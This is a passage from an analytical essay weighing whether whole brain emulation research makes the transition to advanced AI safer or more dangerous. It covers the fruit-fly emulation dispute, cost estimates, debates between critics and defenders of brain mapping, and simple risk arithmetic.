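Other people in the field objected to the word "uploaded". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, complained of "Science by Press Release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked for agreed tests of success. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, quotes a neuroscientist who wanted more than "cool visuals". The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after the announcement, another team used a neural network built on the worm's connectome to control a digital fly's body. Worms have no legs, so a digital body that walks convincingly is poor evidence that the brain model controlling it is right.

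A harder test would be to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain and see whether the model showed the same learning. Eon's model would do poorly on any test of new learning, because none of its four ingredients changes with experience. A researcher told the McGovern Institute that scientists haven't agreed on what would count as good enough, so it is hard to know what the 91 per cent means.

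A human emulation is much further away. With present electron microscopes, scanning one brain would take 190,000 machine-years and cost about $100 billion. A newer method, which swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, might cut the cost to about $4 billion if engineers can combine it with faster optics. Somebody would then have to correct the resulting map. Experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron in one sample of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, though AI is rapidly taking over this job.

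In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human emulation tens of billions by the late 2040s. His guesses assume that somebody first succeeds with a much smaller brain, and he says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide doing this work.

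*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that research spending on AI is $100 billion to $200 billion a year, thousands of times what is spent specifically on emulation. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On these estimates, designed AI will almost certainly arrive before emulation.

### The case against the research

A recent LessWrong post makes the fullest case that emulation research is harmful by default. The critic objects to everything researchers would have to produce on the way to a finished emulation, but would welcome the emulation itself and thinks its risks would be worth taking given the danger from AI.

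Emulation researchers would have to produce partial emulations, which are models that capture some of the brain's useful mechanisms without reproducing a whole person. Examples include an accurate simulation of one neuron over several days and a working piece of cortex that couldn't speak. The critic thinks partial emulations are unavoidable because some parts of the problem are much easier than others. Small brains are easier to emulate than large ones, and a cell's quick electrical signals are easier to model than the slow chemical changes by which it learns. The critic therefore expects researchers to understand much of the brain long before they understand all of it.

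AI developers could then reuse parts of an emulation. If a project published a faithful emulation of a mouse, a company could take the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning, make it many times larger and train it on whatever it liked. The result might learn as efficiently as a brain but have no human motives. The critic says that Flourish, a start-up that reportedly has $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm, would be eager to use better tools.

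By contrast, the benefit comes only if the research almost completely succeeds. The critic reckons that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, because a mind can lack much of what makes people humane and still be very capable. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse. A project is much more likely to stall in that range than to finish, so its expected effect is bad.

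The claim about order seems right, and even people who defend some of the research accept it. The percentages are only guesses, and nobody knows at what point the danger would begin. One reader thought the critic was too favorable to emulation, since even complete success would create people far more powerful than everyone else. But the argument most needs support for its middle step, in which AI developers use a finding about brains to build a better AI.

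### What AI has learned from brains

AI researchers have so far learned rather little from neuroscience. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether neuroscience helped cause each of the main advances in deep learning. On a generous count, neuroscience contributed about 20 per cent of the progress over the field's whole history, 5 per cent over the past fifteen years and almost nothing in the past five. The paper estimates that it will contribute 3 per cent in future. If $100 million buys about 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience, it brings AI forward by 3 per cent of 7 per cent of a year, or less than a day.

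The author says that the language model Claude wrote most of the appendices, and the figures are rough. They also describe a small investment. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, the $30 billion that a human emulation might cost would bring AI forward by seven or eight months, which is a lot to anyone who thinks alignment researchers are short of time.

The critic accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. That is a fair reply, since poor maps of the brain can't show how useful a good one would be. But it leaves the critic without any evidence that ideas would pass from a good map to AI. Another reader pointed out that engineers can inspect every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it works, so a complete record of a brain might not reveal its algorithm either.

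A company might not need to understand a piece of brain to enlarge and train it, but it would need a reason to prefer that piece to what it already has. Simulating neurons takes enormous amounts of computing, and the chips that AI companies own are suited to a quite different kind of arithmetic. A programmer would probably have to rewrite any borrowed mechanism in a simpler form, which requires some understanding of how it works.

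Another objection is that AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brain research, so a leak would hardly matter, and that if governments stopped the companies, emulation would be safe to work on in the meantime. The critic has a good answer to the first part. People who want to emulate a human usually hope the emulation could do something existing AI can't, such as find a way to make AI safe. If brains have such an ability, a successful project must reproduce it in a computer, and will probably reproduce much of it before the emulation is complete. The critic also thinks emulation projects would undermine a ban on AI research, because they would be looking for powerful learning algorithms under another name.

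### A closed project

Researchers could try to avoid this problem by doing all the work in secret and publishing nothing until the emulation was finished. The critic thinks such secrecy is implausible for a project that would last many years. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and even the news that something is possible encourages others to try it.

The size of the project supports this. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and, at its peak, between 1,500 and 4,000 workers. To use invented figures, if 2,000 people work on the project for ten years and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something important in any year, the chance that nobody leaks is about one in 500 million.

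But most of those people would be slicing and staining tissue and would know nothing about how neurons learn. If only the fifty people who build the model have dangerous knowledge, the chance of a leak over ten years falls to about 39 per cent. That is still high, but a government might accept it. A project could also do the scanning openly and start the secret part only once it had all the data.

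In principle, researchers could also copy a brain without learning anything general about it, by recording the position of every atom and simulating the atoms on a computer. The critic grants that this is coherent but thinks it would never work in practice, because every realistic plan saves effort by finding out which details matter. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of it, so the method itself would be useful to others.

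The critic allows that racing to finish an emulation project might make sense in one case, where some other group has already worked out the brain's learning algorithms but hasn't yet built a dangerous AI with them. The project would then reveal little that wasn't already known.

### Mapping the drives before the learning

Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI and its safety, distinguishes between kinds of brain research that the critic's argument treats as about equally dangerous. He says the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, which are much the same from place to place. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits that produce innate drives such as hunger and, he thinks, the social instincts behind compassion. Somebody who understood the learning algorithms could build AGI, but might need to understand the drives to make it kind. He therefore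 wants scientists to understand the drives first, and complains that nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning.

Byrnes thinks connectomes would help mainly with the drives. A map of the cortex, like a printout of the connection strengths in a trained language model, would record the results of learning but not directly show how the learning worked. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a map of the whole brain would add little about it. Much less is known about the deep circuits. In a comment on the critic's post, Byrnes estimates that this part of the brain has a few thousand groups of neurons and that researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate, the job would take centuries.

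Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case for mapping entire mammalian brains. The cubic millimetres that scientists have mapped so far come from the cortex and leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Without maps of those structures, they argue, AI researchers can only train a system's outward behaviour, for example by asking people to rate its answers.

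Byrnes applies this defence to brain mapping but not to emulation projects in general. He agrees with the critic that an organisation close to a true human emulation would already have produced something dangerous. In his view, anyone who understands a brain well enough to emulate it also understands it well enough to build a brain-like AI, and somebody would probably build that first. He thinks that if complete maps of human brains were already stored by the time people had that understanding, the race would at least be close, and with effort and luck emulations might come first by a year or two.

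In the comments, the critic concedes some points about mapping but doubts that it would help much with alignment. Research that is safe because it avoids the question of how intelligence works may, for that reason, fail to explain what a very intelligent mind would end up wanting. The critic mostly wants to delay AGI for as long as possible and opposes almost anything that might bring it sooner. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to stop basic research worldwide, so he would accept a small chance of speeding AI up in return for real progress on alignment. He says the weight given to avoiding a speed-up should be "high but not infinite".

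Byrnes's distinction between the two kinds of machinery seems useful even if his theory of the cortex is wrong, because it lets people assess each project instead of worrying about the research in general. The timetable is a bigger problem for him. In 2023 he wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for a whole human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer at a laboratory that had helped map the fly replied that even a whole mouse connectome in about ten years was somewhat optimistic. In the later exchange, Byrnes speaks of a bare human connectome in 2040 or 2050. If AGI arrives in five to ten years, that will be too late to use. He answers that such methods take so long to develop that people should start now in case AGI comes later.

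Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarises a discussion at a workshop that Carboncopies held in March 2019. Its founder, Randal Koene, raised the possibility that emulation research might supply the crucial insight for a superintelligent AI. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily do so, and might not help AI research very much. Their reasoning, as Wiley explains it, was that emulation depends on reproducing what individual neurons do, and the builders could manage this without knowing what algorithm the neurons carry out together.

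Hanson's comparison with porting software also applies to safety. If he is right, emulation is easier than it looks, and the research reveals less about the brain that AI developers could use. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks simulating a brain in practice requires working out which details matter. Existing models don't settle this. Building Eon's fly took very little understanding of the brain, but the fly doesn't learn, and learning is what both Byrnes and the critic worry about.

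Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and two organisations concerned with existential risk, suggested at the workshop that there might be very capable emulations that were not quite human, and that giving up some humanity might bring an advantage. He also doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, just as improving horses would not have kept them competitive with cars. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible way to make a self-improving AI and expected engineers to do better from scratch. If he is right, AI developers have less reason to borrow from emulation research, but emulations, once they exist, are also less likely to stay ahead of designed AI.

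### Two transitions and a third kind of mind

Even a project that leaked nothing might not make the world safer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the objection, which Eth reports, that developing emulation first means surviving two dangerous transitions instead of one.

The invented risks used earlier were 10 per cent for the move to emulations and 30 per cent for humans building designed AI. On those figures, the chance of avoiding disaster without emulations is 70 per cent. If emulations came first but handled designed AI no better than humans would, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. If they cut the risk from designed AI to 10 per cent, it would rise to 81 per cent. Bostrom thought emulations would probably lower that risk, but found it very unclear whether they would lower it enough to offset the risk of moving to emulations. He thought developing emulations first was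 attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about humans managing AI by themselves.

A push for emulation might instead produce AI that loosely follows the principles of the brain. Daniel Eth, in his 2017 comparison of routes to AGI, agrees with Bostrom that this kind of AI is more dangerous than either emulations or AI that engineers design from the ground up. It would be messier than other designed AI, and so harder to align with any chosen values, and it would lack the safeguards, such as compassion, that an emulation would inherit. Eth still prefers emulation to come first, so he favours research on tiny probes that can record activity inside brain cells. He thinks emulation probably can't succeed without them, whereas brain-inspired AI might.

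The critic's argument fits into the same arithmetic. As before, *a* is the risk in the move to emulations, and *b* and *c* are the risks when humans and emulations build designed AI. Let *d* be the risk from brain-inspired AI. A push for emulation has some chance *s* of getting emulations first and some chance *p* of giving somebody brain-inspired AI instead. Otherwise it changes nothing. The push makes the world safer if

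s[(1 − a)(1 − c) − (1 − b)] > p(d − b)

With the same figures, *c* at 10 per cent and an invented 40 per cent for *d*, the left side is 0.11*s* and the right side is 0.10*p*. The push then helps only if it is nearly as likely to produce emulations first as to produce brain-inspired AI. If emulations cut the later risk only to 20 per cent, the push must be five times as likely to produce emulations first as to produce brain-inspired AI.

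Most of the disagreement is about *s* and *p*. The critic thinks *p* is much larger than *s* for any project that makes real progress. Byrnes thinks *p* is small for brain mapping, and the workshop's conclusion implies that it may be small for emulation too. The 2026 estimates imply that *p* is tiny and *s* is even smaller for any likely amount of spending, so the research would do very little harm and even less good.

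The risk *d* may also have moved closer to *b* since Eth wrote. He contrasted messy brain-inspired AI with designed AI that engineers might understand, but the leading systems are now trained networks that nobody understands very well. If brain-inspired AI would be no harder to align than these networks, a leak would do harm mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

### If designed AI comes first

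An advanced AI could make emulation possible much sooner than the 2040s, but the work would still take months. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Testing the method on a mouse might take two to four months, and preparing and scanning a human brain might take another two to four. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a total of six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

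The first emulations would also be slow and expensive. Each would need about 20,000 H100 chips to hold the state of its synapses, which would cost roughly $40,000 an hour. The emulation has to update ten thousand times per second of experience, and all the chips must exchange signals between updates. At a hundred times human speed, each update would have to finish in a millionth of a second, about as long as one message takes to cross the network. Present hardware could practically reach only about five times human speed, which would reduce Salamon's four thousand years to twenty. An AI might design better chips or train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but nobody knows whether the imitation would stay faithful over months or years.

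If designed AI is already cheaper and better at nearly everything by the time emulations arrive, emulations won't set wages, and competition between families of copies won't shape the economy. Emulations will also be too late to design the first powerful AI. The objection that emulation research hastens AI mostly no longer applies either, although learning how a brain mechanism works might still help improve existing AI.

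Emulations could still influence what comes next if governments halted AI at the point where it could help to build them but was not yet beyond control. Getting them a little earlier would matter only if the halt was about to collapse. If the halt has a constant chance *h* of ending each month, and emulations take *T* months to build, then finishing Δ months sooner gains about

hΔe⁻ʰᵀ

in the probability that they arrive in time. This is largest when *h* is 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months, and a third of a month saved by $100 million of research done beforehand, the gain is at most about 1 per cent. The author gives only a 1 per cent chance to a future in which such a halt happens and emulations are useful in it.

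Some dangers to and from emulations would exist whether emulation or AI came first. An emulation that learned by slightly wrong rules could drift away from the person scanned, whoever built it. A stolen copy would be just as helpless in a world with AI, and once computing became cheap enough, its owner could still mistreat it in private. Emulations would still need protection from slavery, and other people from the most harmful emulations.

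The difficulty of these problems would depend on what kind of AI came first. An aligned AI could enforce the law on emulations, as Dearnaley wants, and could find safer ways to make them. An unfriendly AI would probably leave no humans alive to scan. If the AI simply obeyed a small group of people, they could order it to emulate them. The AI would already have made them powerful, but emulation would mean they no longer had to grow old or choose successors.
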